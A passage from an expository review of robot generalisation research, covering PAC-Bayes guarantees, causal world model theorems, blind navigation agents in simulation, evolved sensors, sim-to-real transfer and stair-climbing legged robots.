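where C_train is the average cost in the training environments and C_new is the expected cost in new ones. D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training moved the policy away from the starting distribution. The square root is therefore larger for a policy that adapted itself closely to the training environments, and it shrinks as N grows.

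In one simulation, a wheeled robot used a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar gave it 50 possible policies, all equally likely at the start, so D(P‖P₀) could be at most ln 50 ≈ 3.9. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives the largest gaps shown in the table. The guaranteed collision rates come from a tighter version of the same bound, and the actual rates come from tests in 100,000 new environments.

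| Training environments | Largest gap from the formula | Guaranteed collision rate | Actual collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Making the gap ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many environments. The robot hardly improved between 100 and 10,000 environments, since it had only 50 simple policies to choose from. The extra environments mainly improved the guarantee. In a hardware test, a small drone using a simulated depth sensor avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 flights. Its guaranteed success rate was 88.6 per cent.

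The formula also helps explain the zookeeper's mistake. In an invented example, there are 1,000 training zoos, and learning to read maps moves a large neural network 1,000 nats from its starting distribution. The map policy never fails in training, but its gap is about 0.71, so the bound guarantees only that its failure rate in new zoos is at most 71 per cent. Looking through windows fails 5 per cent of the time in training, but if it is one of 50 simple policies, its gap is only 0.08, which guarantees a failure rate of at most 13 per cent. An engineer who chose the policy with the lower bound would choose the windows, and would switch to the map only with more than 150,000 training zoos. Because the bound is cautious, the map policy might be better with far fewer.

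*PAC-DP* (2026) turns a bound of this type into a training objective for diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. Its policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies, especially with few demonstrations, and they ran on a real arm. But the bound applies to the error in removing noise, so it does not guarantee a success rate in a new kitchen.

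### The same-source assumption

The guarantee requires every training environment to be an independent draw from the same source as the new ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement learning violates the assumption of independent data. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar avoid part of this problem by counting a whole environment as one data point, so successive moments within a run can depend on each other. The environments themselves must still be independent, so a thousand rooms in ten buildings, each with nearly identical rooms, may count as little more than ten environments. With N = 10, the largest gap in the example above is 0.72.

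The guarantee does not cover a robot that trains in one city's flats and then works in another city's warehouses. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar extend it to such shifts, but engineers have to know in advance an upper limit, B, on the divergence between the old source of environments and the new one. In their test, the cylinders in the new environments were on average 11 centimetres larger in radius, and B was 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed maximum collision rate was 7.0 per cent without a shift and 19.7 per cent for any shift with a divergence of up to B. The actual rate with the larger cylinders was about 8 per cent.

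Even unlimited training environments would not remove this penalty. At the robot's collision rate without a shift, about 5.5 per cent, they could not bring the guarantee for shifts of this size much below 17 per cent. If the new source produces something that never occurs in the old one, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee, as when a robot that trained only with a dock at 6 metres has to find one at 8 metres.

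### Robustness and causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024) studied what an agent must have learned if it copes with many such shifts, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A *causal model* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each effect given its direct causes. It predicts what happens when someone changes part of the world, which correlations alone cannot do. For example, if a poster always hangs above a charging dock, the two are perfectly correlated, but a causal model also shows that moving the poster would not move the dock.

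Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and is told which shift has occurred. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a fixed rule, such as moving an object one metre to the left, and random mixtures of these. The agent's *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. If its regret is at most δ under every such shift, then, except in rare, finely balanced environments, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. The model's errors are proportional to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact when δ is 0. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

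The proof works out probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that the robot at the two doors has only one try, and that someone tells it that the exit has been moved to door B with probability q. If the exit was originally behind A with probability p, door A succeeds with probability p(1 − q), and the best policy is to choose A as long as this is more than one half. An observer can find p without the robot reporting it, by raising q until the robot switches to B. If it switches at q = 1/6, then p × 5/6 = 1/2, so p = 0.6.

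### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to detect a shift with their own sensors, whereas the theorem's agent is told about it. Richens and Everitt reply in their paper that being told makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs with that help is also needed without it. This defends the theorem's logic but makes the theorem harder to apply. The theorem assumes low regret both with and without the shift, which a robot cannot achieve if its sensors cannot detect a shift that calls for a different action.

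In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the agent is told which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical hallways, but the exit is on the left in the first and on the right in the second, and a sign at the entrance shows which. If a robot passes the sign and then chooses correctly at least 90 per cent of the time in both buildings, it goes left in at least 90 per cent of runs in the first and at most 10 per cent in the second. It sees the same hallway in both, so its memory has to account for the difference. By their theorem, the distributions of its memory in the two buildings must be at least 0.8 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

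Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect the environment, which is untrue of any robot that moves objects. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this assumption and extend the result to tasks with many steps and partial observability. Their example is an industrial robot that moves around and uses tools to transform products.

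The hardest condition to meet is low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables the robot cannot sense. No engineer could test a robot on all of these interventions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a specified set of test tasks. Each task is a bet on how often an action will have a given result in n attempts. If the agent bets well, the error in the reconstructed model falls roughly as 1/√n. The agent needs to learn only the distinctions that the tasks test, and with n = 1 it may need no accurate model at all. A robot that passes a narrow set of tests may therefore know very little about why its actions work.

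The forum post also disputes the term "world model", because the theorem is about behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the robot's decisions, but this does not prove that the robot's neural network contains a separate part that represents the model and uses it to plan. Only the behaviour matters for predicting success in a new place, but the distinction is important to an engineer who hopes to find and inspect the model inside the network.

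### Combining the three results

Suppose a robot with 50 possible policies trains in 10,000 corridors, where the distance to the dock varies but a poster always hangs above it, and the robot docks every time. The PAC-Bayes formula then gives an upper bound of 2.6 per cent on its failure rate in new corridors from the same source. This bound applies even if the robot uses the poster as a shortcut and would fail every time if someone moved the posters. Training in another 90,000 corridors of the same kind would lower the bound to below 1 per cent without making the robot any less likely to follow the poster.

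Engineers can prevent this by including corridors where the poster and the dock are apart. So when conditions change, examples that separate cues help more than the same number of additional ordinary ones. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) supports this with experiments in games, where stronger interventions in the training data led to more accurate causal models and better predictions under unfamiliar conditions.

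No training set can separate every pair of cues, so a robot will sometimes follow the wrong one, such as a poster instead of a dock. If it has memory and can sense that it has reached the poster without touching a dock, it can look elsewhere. A contact switch that added nothing to the robot's training score could therefore be essential in a new place. First attempts would also have to fail sometimes during training, or training would not teach the robot to use the switch.

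*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) combines these ideas in one framework. It represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, and the robot tracks the probability of each combination of state and environment. In the two-door example, the robot starts with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, then changes them to 0 and 1 when it finds A locked. This calculation is easy because there are only two possible buildings and the robot knows what they are, but a robot in an unfamiliar house has no such list of possibilities.

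## Simulation experiments: changing only the senses or only the training world

Simulated robots can practise in hundreds of buildings far faster than physical robots can. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used simulation to test how well a robot can get around an unfamiliar house if it senses only its own movement.

### Blind navigators in unfamiliar houses

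The simulated robot is a cylinder 20 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres tall, and the houses are 3D scans of real buildings. At the start of each run, the robot receives the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. At each step it can move forward by 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its only sensor reports its position and heading relative to the start, without error. It has no camera, depth sensor or contact switch.

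Wijmans and colleagues trained this blind navigator by reinforcement learning in 483 buildings, for about 2 billion steps. Its reward at each step was the reduction in the length of the shortest route around the walls to the goal, minus a small penalty for taking time. Stopping at the goal earned a further 2.5. The reward gave the robot indirect information about the walls during training, but the robot received no reward during testing. Its policy was a neural network whose memory started empty in every run.

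The researchers then tested it in 18 buildings that it had never visited, with 56 runs in each. It reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of runs, but its routes were much longer than necessary. The usual measure of path efficiency gives each run a score of

S × d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, d is the length of the shortest route, and l is the distance the robot travelled. The blind navigator averaged 62.9 per cent. Failed runs score 0, so the average for successful runs alone was about 66 per cent. A typical route was therefore roughly one and a half times as long as it needed to be.

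A navigator with a depth camera reached the goal in 94.0 per cent of runs, with a path efficiency of 83.0 per cent. But it had trained on a different, larger set of buildings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera. The larger training set should have favoured it, which makes the equal success rates more striking but may also explain some of the difference in efficiency.

The blind navigator can make up for its lack of sight by bumping into things and trying again, because a collision in this simulator only slows it down. In a real house, the same behaviour could damage the robot or the furniture.

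Wijmans and colleagues also compared the navigator with a Bug algorithm, a type of rule from the 1980s. The robot heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it can get past. They gave one version an unfair advantage by telling it at each wall whether turning left or right was better. This version always reached the goal, but its path efficiency was only 46 per cent. The blind navigator had therefore learned something better than plain wall-following.

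### One building or many

The blind navigator still spent most of each run close to a wall, although its reward favoured short routes. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that this was partly because it could not identify the building it was in. To test this, they trained new navigators, each in one of three buildings, and measured positions from a fixed point in the building rather than from the start of the run. These navigators learned routes with a path efficiency of 99 per cent and did not follow walls. They reached the goal in 100 per cent of runs in the training building but 0 per cent in new buildings.

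Fixed coordinates make routes easy to memorise because each reading always refers to the same place. If "3 metres east, 2 metres north" is always the kitchen doorway, the robot can learn which way to go from there. When the coordinates start afresh in each run, the same reading can be the doorway in one run and a cupboard in the next, even in the same building, so the robot has to learn a method for finding a route. A robot that has memorised routes by fixed coordinates fails in a new building because the same coordinates refer to different places there.

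Both kinds of navigator had the same network, learning method and type of sensor, so the contrast between them is strong evidence that training conditions can determine whether a robot memorises routes or learns to explore. However, the experiment changed both the number of buildings and the coordinates. Separating their effects would require training a navigator in one building with coordinates that reset at the start of each run.

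The researchers did not try any number of buildings between 1 and 483, so their results do not show how many a robot needs.

A robot can memorise a route with even less sensing. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) evolved small neural networks to solve mazes. In each generation, they kept the best tenth of 250 networks and made random changes to the rest. The standard networks received the distance to the nearest obstacle on each of four sides and the direction of the goal. Others received no input and relied on memory alone.

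The networks without any input still solved the mazes by memorising a sequence of actions, but they took longer to evolve. In a moderately difficult maze, evolution found a solution after 12 generations on average with sensors and 96 without. In a harder maze, it took an average of 153 generations with sensors and 1,155 without. When the networks without sensors were given a simple timer as their only input, the averages fell to 38 generations in the moderate maze and 597 in the harder one, because the timer helped them keep their place in the sequence.

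These networks are open-loop policies, and Herel and colleagues report that the networks failed completely from a slightly different starting point. Success in the training maze therefore shows very little about whether a robot uses its sensors. The networks with sensors also evolved in a maze that never changed, so their training did not ensure that they could handle a new starting point.

### What the blind navigator remembers

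The blind navigator has to discover walls by bumping into them, yet it has no contact sensor. It can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, much as the odometer robot in the corridor could detect the dock. To check whether it had learned to do this, Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify collisions from the navigator's memory. The classifier was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and still 96 per cent when it used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the memory. The navigator had in effect learned to detect collisions, although its reward had no term for them.

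The navigator also uses much older information. When the researchers limited its memory to the most recent k steps, it almost never reached the goal with k = 1. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, the number of steps in which the robot travels 89 metres on average.

This test may exaggerate how much memory the task requires, because the network had not trained with a shortened memory. Networks that trained with a fixed limit did better at the same k. But even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, these networks did not match the one with unlimited memory. The result fits the theory that a robot in an unknown environment generally needs memory.

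To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from a navigator that had reached its goal into a second blind navigator, which they had trained to use such memories. They gave the second navigator the same starting point and goal. The test buildings were new to both navigators, so anything useful in the memory must have come from the first navigator's trip.

The second navigator had a path efficiency of 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. Part of this gain comes from leaving out the runs in which the first navigator failed. A fairer comparison is with navigators that started with an empty memory, and the second navigator, with its transplanted memory, beat these by 13 percentage points. It also beat navigators given memories from an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same route, by the same margin. The benefit therefore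 depended on the first navigator having learned what to store about the route.

The second navigator cut out many of the first one's looping detours and took shortcuts across parts of the floor that the first had never visited. The researchers examined 216 of the first navigator's runs and found that 62 per cent contained at least one detour that looped back on itself. These detours averaged about 8 metres. The transplant worked about equally well for the return trip from the goal to the start, which a memorised list of turns would not explain.

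Another test used a separate network to draw a floor plan from the navigator's memory. The researchers scored each drawn plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two plans covered together. The average score was 32.5 per cent with the trained navigator's memory and 12.5 per cent with an untrained network's. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the blind navigator builds an implicit map. However, some of the detail came from the drawing network, which had learned what houses usually look like. For example, when the navigator had followed one wall, the plan often showed a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

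The same test gave mixed results for a navigator with a depth camera. Its memory produced slightly worse plans than an untrained network's by the overlap measure (40.1 per cent against 42.9), but better plans by another measure of accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that navigators build maps only if the task has no easier solution. A robot that can see the next doorway has less need to remember where it is. If they are right, adding a camera changes what a robot learns to remember as well as what it can see. They could not check this with a transplant, because navigators with cameras already take routes too short to improve much.

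### Viewpoint and variety

Robots whose sensors provide the same information can still generalise differently. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained simulated robots to follow written instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". The robots learned to lift ten objects but practised putting only three of them on the bed. The researchers then tested whether the robots could put the other seven there without further training.

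One robot moved around a 3D room and saw it from its own position. Another moved around a 9-by-9 grid, which it saw in a fixed view from above. Both succeeded in 99 per cent of training runs. In the test, the first succeeded in 63 per cent of runs and the second in 40 per cent.

These two worlds differ in many ways, so the researchers changed only the viewpoint in the grid. They centred the view on the robot, so the scene shifted whenever it moved. Success fell slightly in training, to 93 per cent, but rose in the test from 40 to 60 per cent.

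Hill and colleagues also tested a centred view large enough to show the whole room at all times, because the original covered only 5 by 5 squares and the robot might have generalised better by seeing less. With the larger view the robot scored 64 per cent, so the improvement did not come from hiding part of the room. The centred view probably helped because an object at a given position relative to the robot always appears in the same place in the image. When the bed is immediately to the robot's right, the pair can appear in 72 different positions in the fixed view but only one in the centred view, so what the robot learns in one corner of the room applies everywhere.

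The centred view made generalisation easier in this case because it presented the same information in a more convenient form. In theory, the fixed view is at least as good, since a program could calculate the centred view from it if the robot's position was visible. But a robot that has practised with only three objects has a policy far from the best possible one, so the form of the information can still make a difference.

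In another experiment, Hill and colleagues varied the number of objects in training. The robot had to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with a box and one other object. It learned to find many objects by name but practised the "not" instructions with only some of them. The researchers then tested "not" with eight other objects.

With 6 practice objects, the robot scored 100 per cent in training but only 40 per cent in the test, worse than choosing at random, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a label for the other five practice objects. The test score rose to 60 per cent with 40 objects and 78 per cent with 100, even though the training score fell to 97 and then 91 per cent.

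Moving around may provide another kind of variety. Hill and colleagues trained two neural networks to pick out objects by colour and shape, then tested them on new combinations, such as a red hat after training on red balls and blue hats. One network controlled a robot that could walk up to the objects, and it was right every time in the test. The other saw only a still image from the robot's starting point and was right 80 per cent of the time.

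Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the many views that the moving robot had of each object in training. But the moving robot could also approach the objects during the test, and it learned by reinforcement learning while the other network learned from labelled examples. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference came from the variety of views in training. All of these tasks are also much easier than handling real objects. For example, the robot could lift every object in almost the same way, regardless of its shape.

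### Eyes that evolve for a task

The researchers chose the sensors in all of these experiments, but in *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) let the sensors evolve. An evolutionary algorithm generated designs that differed in the number of eyes, their positions and the number of light receptors in each eye. For every design, the researchers trained a new neural network from scratch by reinforcement learning, for up to a million steps. The designs that earned the most reward then shaped the next generation, which did not inherit any learned behaviour.

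In every population, the simulated animals started with a single eye that had one receptor. In one task, they had to travel through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most had about seven eyes with four receptors each, spread around the body to give a wide view. In the other task, they had to find a "food" ball among "poison" balls that had the same surface pattern in a different orientation. These animals evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each, which gave them a sharp view.

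A separate experiment tested whether a larger neural network could make up for poor eyesight. Larger networks made fewer errors, but only if vision was sharp enough. Blurred vision limited performance regardless of network size, as the theoretical limits on sensors would predict. Finding food required much sharper vision than getting through the maze. Remembering more past images partly compensated for a small network, especially when the balls moved.

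Tiwary and colleagues also changed one part of the eye while keeping the task the same. Without a lens, only a small pupil gave a sharp image, but it let in little light. The eyes evolved into near-pinholes, and the animals found food only sporadically. After 30 generations, the researchers allowed lenses to evolve. Performance dipped at first because the early lenses had random shapes, but later generations had proper lenses and larger pupils. By generation 130, the best animals found food reliably.

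In MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*, Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist not involved in the work, praised the simulation for modelling vision together with the behaviour it supports. Earlier models of eye evolution had treated vision in isolation. But the simulation still omits a lot of biology. The eyes that evolved in the maze resemble those of an unusual group of parasitic insects rather than the compound eyes that most insects have. Tiwary and colleagues think this is because they did not model some features that make compound eyes successful, such as nerves pooling signals from neighbouring receptors.

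For robots, the main limitation is that each design had to succeed only at the task it had trained on. The experiments show which eyes suit a particular training environment, but not which would work best in a new one. An engineer who chose sensors this way could end up with a robot that has too few sensors for its next job.

### From simulation to real floors

*An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2021) tested how well simulated training carries over to two real buildings, a furnished nineteenth-century French castle and a modern office. Navigators trained in simulation controlled a small wheeled robot without any further training. The robot had a colour and depth camera, and a separate positioning system gave it the distance and direction to the goal.

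Sadek and colleagues compared navigators trained on three sets of buildings. The first set contained 72 scanned buildings, none of them used in the test. The second was a scan of the test building itself, and the third combined the two. The table shows how often each navigator reached the goal.

| Training buildings | Castle, simulated | Castle, real | Office, simulated | Office, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
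| 72 other buildings | 73% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The test building | 100% | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| Both | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Across the two real buildings, the navigator whose training combined variety and familiarity succeeded in 20 of 21 runs, while the two navigators trained with only one of these each succeeded in 16 of 21. With so few runs, chance could account for much of the difference.

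The simulated results also did not reliably predict which of the first two navigators would do better in reality. In the castle, the navigator trained on other buildings did worse in simulation but better in reality. In the office, the reverse happened. Even the navigator that had never trained in the test building had some help from a map, because the positioning system used one to locate the robot.

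Sadek and colleagues then examined when the navigators used their cameras by calculating, for each action, how strongly a small change in the image would have affected the network's choice. On straight stretches, the image had little influence, and the robot mostly followed the direction to the goal. The influence rose sharply when boxes blocked the way or the robot had to decide where to turn. When the same boxes stood to one side, the robot largely ignored them. It also ignored the image when it stopped at the goal, since the distance reading was enough.

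This suggests that the navigators had learned to use each sensor where it was useful, rather than relying on one throughout. But the method measures only how sensitive an action is to small changes in the image, not how well the robot would have managed without a camera. The blind navigators provide better evidence of that, although only in simulation.

Sadek and colleagues also added errors to their simulator to see which ones made the results resemble those in the real castle. Most kinds of camera noise had little effect, but errors in the robot's movements mattered much more and sometimes reduced simulated performance below the real robot's. The castle had thick carpets, and the real robot needed far more actions than the simulated one to cover the same route.

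This is a serious concern for the blind navigator, whose movements and sensor readings were free of error. It detects a wall when a forward step takes it less than the full 25 centimetres, but on thick carpet a step could also fall short because a wheel slipped. Errors in its estimated position would also build up. Suppose, for example, that each turn adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, which the sensor does not detect. After 200 turns, the heading would typically be off by √200 ≈ 14 degrees. If the robot then drove 10 metres in a straight line, it would end up about 2.4 metres from its estimated position, which is twelve times the distance allowed for a success.

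Wijmans and colleagues list the lack of movement errors as a limitation of their study. They also point out that houses have a regular layout and that their robot moves along the ground, so the results may not apply to a drone flying through a forest.

Engineers often train walking robots in simulation, but contact with the ground is particularly hard to simulate. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues therefore ran their whole evolutionary experiment on a physical robot (*Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, 2020). The robot has four legs, whose length it can change with built-in motors. Each design consisted of two leg lengths and a repeating path for the feet, and the researchers selected designs for both speed and stability.

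They ran the process five times on a hard carpet and five times on a soft one. Each run tested 256 designs for about 30 seconds each, so the whole experiment took about 21 hours of testing. Its 2,560 short walks provided far less experience than the blind navigator's 2 billion steps.

The best designs from the hard carpet used the full range of lower-leg lengths, while all but one of those from the soft carpet used less than 40 per cent of the available extension. On the soft carpet, the path of the feet also turned more sharply as they left the ground. Only designs from the hard carpet walked faster than 15 metres per minute, probably because longer legs cover more ground with each step. The robot followed a preset foot path on both carpets and did not sense the surface, so these differences came from the training ground, not the sensors.

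Nygaard and colleagues then tested six designs from each carpet on both of these carpets and on two new ones, a hard carpet with large knots and a soft one with loose strands. They put speed and stability on a common scale and measured how much a design's average performance changed between two surfaces. The average change was 0.053 between the two hard carpets and 0.048 between the two soft ones, but it ranged from 0.073 to 0.108 between a hard carpet and a soft one. Performance on a familiar surface was therefore a better guide to performance on a new one when both were hard or both were soft.

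These averages combine the designs from both training carpets, so they do not show that robots evolved on soft ground do better there. Nygaard and colleagues suggest that engineers could store designs for many surfaces and pick one made for similar ground when the robot reaches a new place. Someone would then have to identify the new surface, or the robot would need a sensor that can distinguish hard ground from soft.

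## Walking robots: the effect of sight and of training terrain

The four-legged robot that evolved on carpets repeated a preset foot path and did not react to the ground. Learned policies can react, even without a camera, because joint angles and body tilt change when a foot lands early, late or on a slope. A robot that senses only its own body detects a step only when a foot hits it or misses the floor. A camera or lidar shows the step in advance, but it can also show ground that is not there.

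### Climbing stairs blind

Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, trained Cassie, a human-sized robot with two legs, to climb stairs using only its sense of its own body. They started from a training procedure for flat ground and added staircases to the simulator, without changing the reward. The steps were 10 to 21 centimetres high, with small random differences between them so that the policy could not rely on a staircase being uniform.

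To prepare the policy for a real body, they used *domain randomisation*, which works as follows:

1. Engineers list the properties that the simulator may get wrong and choose a range for each. For Cassie, these included the mass of each part (0.5 to 1.7 times the default), the damping in the joints (0.5 to 3.5 times) and the friction of the ground.
2. At the start of each run, the simulator draws a random value for each property.
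3. The policy practises without access to these values, and training raises its average reward over all the draws.
4. Engineers transfer the policy to the real robot, whose true values should lie somewhere within the ranges.

Training maximises E[J_ξ(π)], where ξ is one set of random values for properties such as mass and friction, and J_ξ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π with those values. A gait that works only at one exact mass or friction scores badly in most runs, so the policy needs a gait that works across the whole range, unless it can estimate the values while the robot moves.

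The simulator also randomised the staircases, and training on them changed how Cassie walked, although the reward contained no term for any of these changes. Policies trained on stairs lifted the foot much higher and brought it down more steeply than policies trained on flat ground. The foot moved forward only 14 centimetres while it was low enough to hit the front of a step, which may keep the robot from stubbing its toe and tripping. The leg also swung backwards faster before landing, as it does in humans and birds.

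The new gait used more energy. The usual measure is the cost of transport,

E / (Mgd)

where E is the energy used by the motors, Mg is the robot's weight and d is the distance. On flat ground in simulation, it was 0.46 for the stair policies and 0.38 for the flat-ground policies. A blind robot has to step high all the time because it does not know when a staircase will begin. Siekmann and colleagues also trained policies with one extra input, a yes-or-no signal that reported stairs within a metre. With the signal off, the cost fell to 0.39, so a single bit of information about the surroundings recovered nearly all the lost efficiency.

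On a real outdoor staircase, the blind Cassie succeeded in 8 of 10 climbs and 10 of 10 descents. It also walked over logs, kerbs and wet grass, which the simulator had not included. In simulation, policies trained on flat ground could hardly climb stairs, and the same was true of policies trained on stairs but without memory. The robot often tripped while climbing slatted stairs, which have no solid front for the foot to bump into, even after Siekmann and colleagues added them to the training.

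### Learning from a teacher that knows the terrain

Blind walking also worked on a four-legged robot, ANYmal. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained it in simulation, and it then crossed rough natural ground using only its sense of its own body. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave ANYmal sight. Lidar or depth cameras supplied a map of ground heights, and the policy took as input the heights at points around each foot.

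Their method, teacher-student training, has three stages:

1. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning in simulation. It has access to the exact ground heights, the friction, the forces on the feet and any pushes on the body. It does not have to estimate any of these, which makes the task easier to learn.
2. A student policy learns to copy the teacher, using only readings that the real robot will have. As in DAgger, the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher corrects it. Training reduces the squared difference between their actions, plus half the squared error of the student's attempt to reconstruct the true heights and the other hidden values.
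3. The student runs on the real robot without further training.

Miki and colleagues deliberately corrupted the student's map. In 60 per cent of training runs, the heights had small errors. In 30 per cent, they had large offsets, like those caused by soft ground or an error in the robot's estimated position. In the remaining 10 per cent, the noise was so large that the map was useless. The student could therefore score well only by learning when to use the map.

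A part of the network called a gate makes this possible. First, a network with memory combines the body readings and the map into a summary m. From m, the gate calculates a list of numbers α between 0 and 1. The student's final estimate of its situation is

b = g(m) + α × v

where g is another small network and v is a list of features extracted from the map, each multiplied by its own number in α. When these numbers are near 0, the map adds almost nothing to g(m). Nobody wrote a rule for when that should happen.

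The researchers tested ANYmal with obstacles that its sensors misread. A foam block looked solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When the foot sank, the robot lowered its estimate of the ground height and kept that estimate after lifting the foot. A clear acrylic block was nearly invisible to the sensors, so the robot walked into it, raised its estimate and changed its gait. With its sensors covered, ANYmal hit the first stair, adjusted and climbed the rest. On the way down it landed hard but did not fall.

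A robot with a different training history failed a similar test. In *Learning Modular Robot Visual-motor Locomotion Policies*, Whitman and Choset (2022) trained one policy for robots assembled from interchangeable legs and wheels, with only slight noise in the sensor readings. A six-legged version climbed a 19-centimetre kerb in all five trials. When the researchers replaced its map with a false one of flat ground, it failed in all five. The robots and obstacles differed, so training may not be the only reason for the different results, but the contrast shows that a second sense is not automatically a backup, because the policy has to be trained with the first one missing or wrong.

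### What sight adds

Miki and colleagues compared their sighted controller with the earlier blind one on wooden steps, with ten trials at each height. The blind controller began to fail often at 20 centimetres, when its front legs got stuck. The sighted one was reliable up to 30.5 centimetres because it lifted its legs higher and leaned forward before contact. At 32 centimetres and above it hesitated, having learned that such steps were at or beyond its limits. On flat ground, the sighted controller walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the blind one. The two controllers also differed in training, so sight may not explain the whole difference in performance. The sighted ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, about the time recommended for people, without falling.

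Its remaining weakness was on narrow ledges and stepping stones, where the map had no data for the ground hidden behind the edge. The policy acted as if the ground continued, so the robot could step off and fall. Miki and colleagues suggest that a future robot could probe the ground with its foot. A robot trained to copy this teacher would not learn to probe, which is another case of the imitation gap.

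Werner, Yang and Ames (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Architecture Is All You Need*. They kept the reward and terrain the same and changed only whether and when a humanoid robot could see. Sight meant an 11-by-11 grid of noisy ground heights. One policy never had sight, another had it throughout training, and a third had it only for the second half. In simulation, each succeeded in about 98 per cent of runs on moderate terrain. The table shows how often they succeeded on a real robot. In the real-robot tests, the stairs were set at an angle to the robot's path, and both ledges gave way underfoot.

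| Training | Stairs up | Stairs down | Tipping ledge | Soft ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind throughout | 3/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Sight throughout | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Blind, then sight | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |

Sight helped on stairs, where the robot has to place its feet precisely, but only if the robot had first learned to balance without it. Werner and colleagues think that the policy trained with sight throughout came to rely on the noisy height measurements for balance as well as for choosing footholds. There were only five trials per task, but the simulations support the result. In unfamiliar simulated conditions, on uneven ground with higher blocks and three times the sensor noise, success averaged 65 per cent for the blind policy, 61 per cent for policies trained with sight throughout and 72 per cent for those trained blind first.

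The form in which a robot receives information about the terrain also matters. In *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reduce the robot's view to four values: whether there were stairs and in which direction they went, the height of the steps, their depth, and the robot's angle to them. A policy that used these values climbed irregular outdoor stairs in 93 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for one that used a grid of heights and 20 per cent for a blind one. The paper does not give the number of attempts. Success still depended on the training range. After training on steps of 12 to 16 centimetres, success in simulation fell from 97.5 per cent at 16 centimetres to 82.7 per cent at 22. The four values also describe only stairs and flat ground, so they would be of little use on rubble.

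Other recent humanoids take depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance, directly as input. *Now You See That* (2026) reports success in 88 of 90 real trials on stairs, platforms and gaps; both failures occurred on the way down outdoor stairs. The humanoid in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) slows down by itself as it approaches difficult terrain, and it climbed six real staircases of different shapes. *STEP* (2026) reports 98 successes in 100 trials, including all 20 in which the robot went up and down stairs backwards, with its camera facing away from the steps it was approaching.

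These trials tested finished systems, so they do not show how much the camera contributed. In simulation, *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) trained a humanoid without its depth camera and found that this blind version failed on small, raised footholds. Missing such a foothold is harder to recover from than bumping into a stair.

### Does variety in training have a cost?

Training on varied terrain made blind Cassie use more energy. Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, found what looks like another drawback of such training in a simulated Cassie that could see. They tested it on slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges, each at 101 levels of difficulty, using tests borrowed from research on how babies learn to walk. One network, trained only on flat ground, produced a gait without using vision. A second network corrected that gait using exact ground heights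 up to 1.5 metres ahead.

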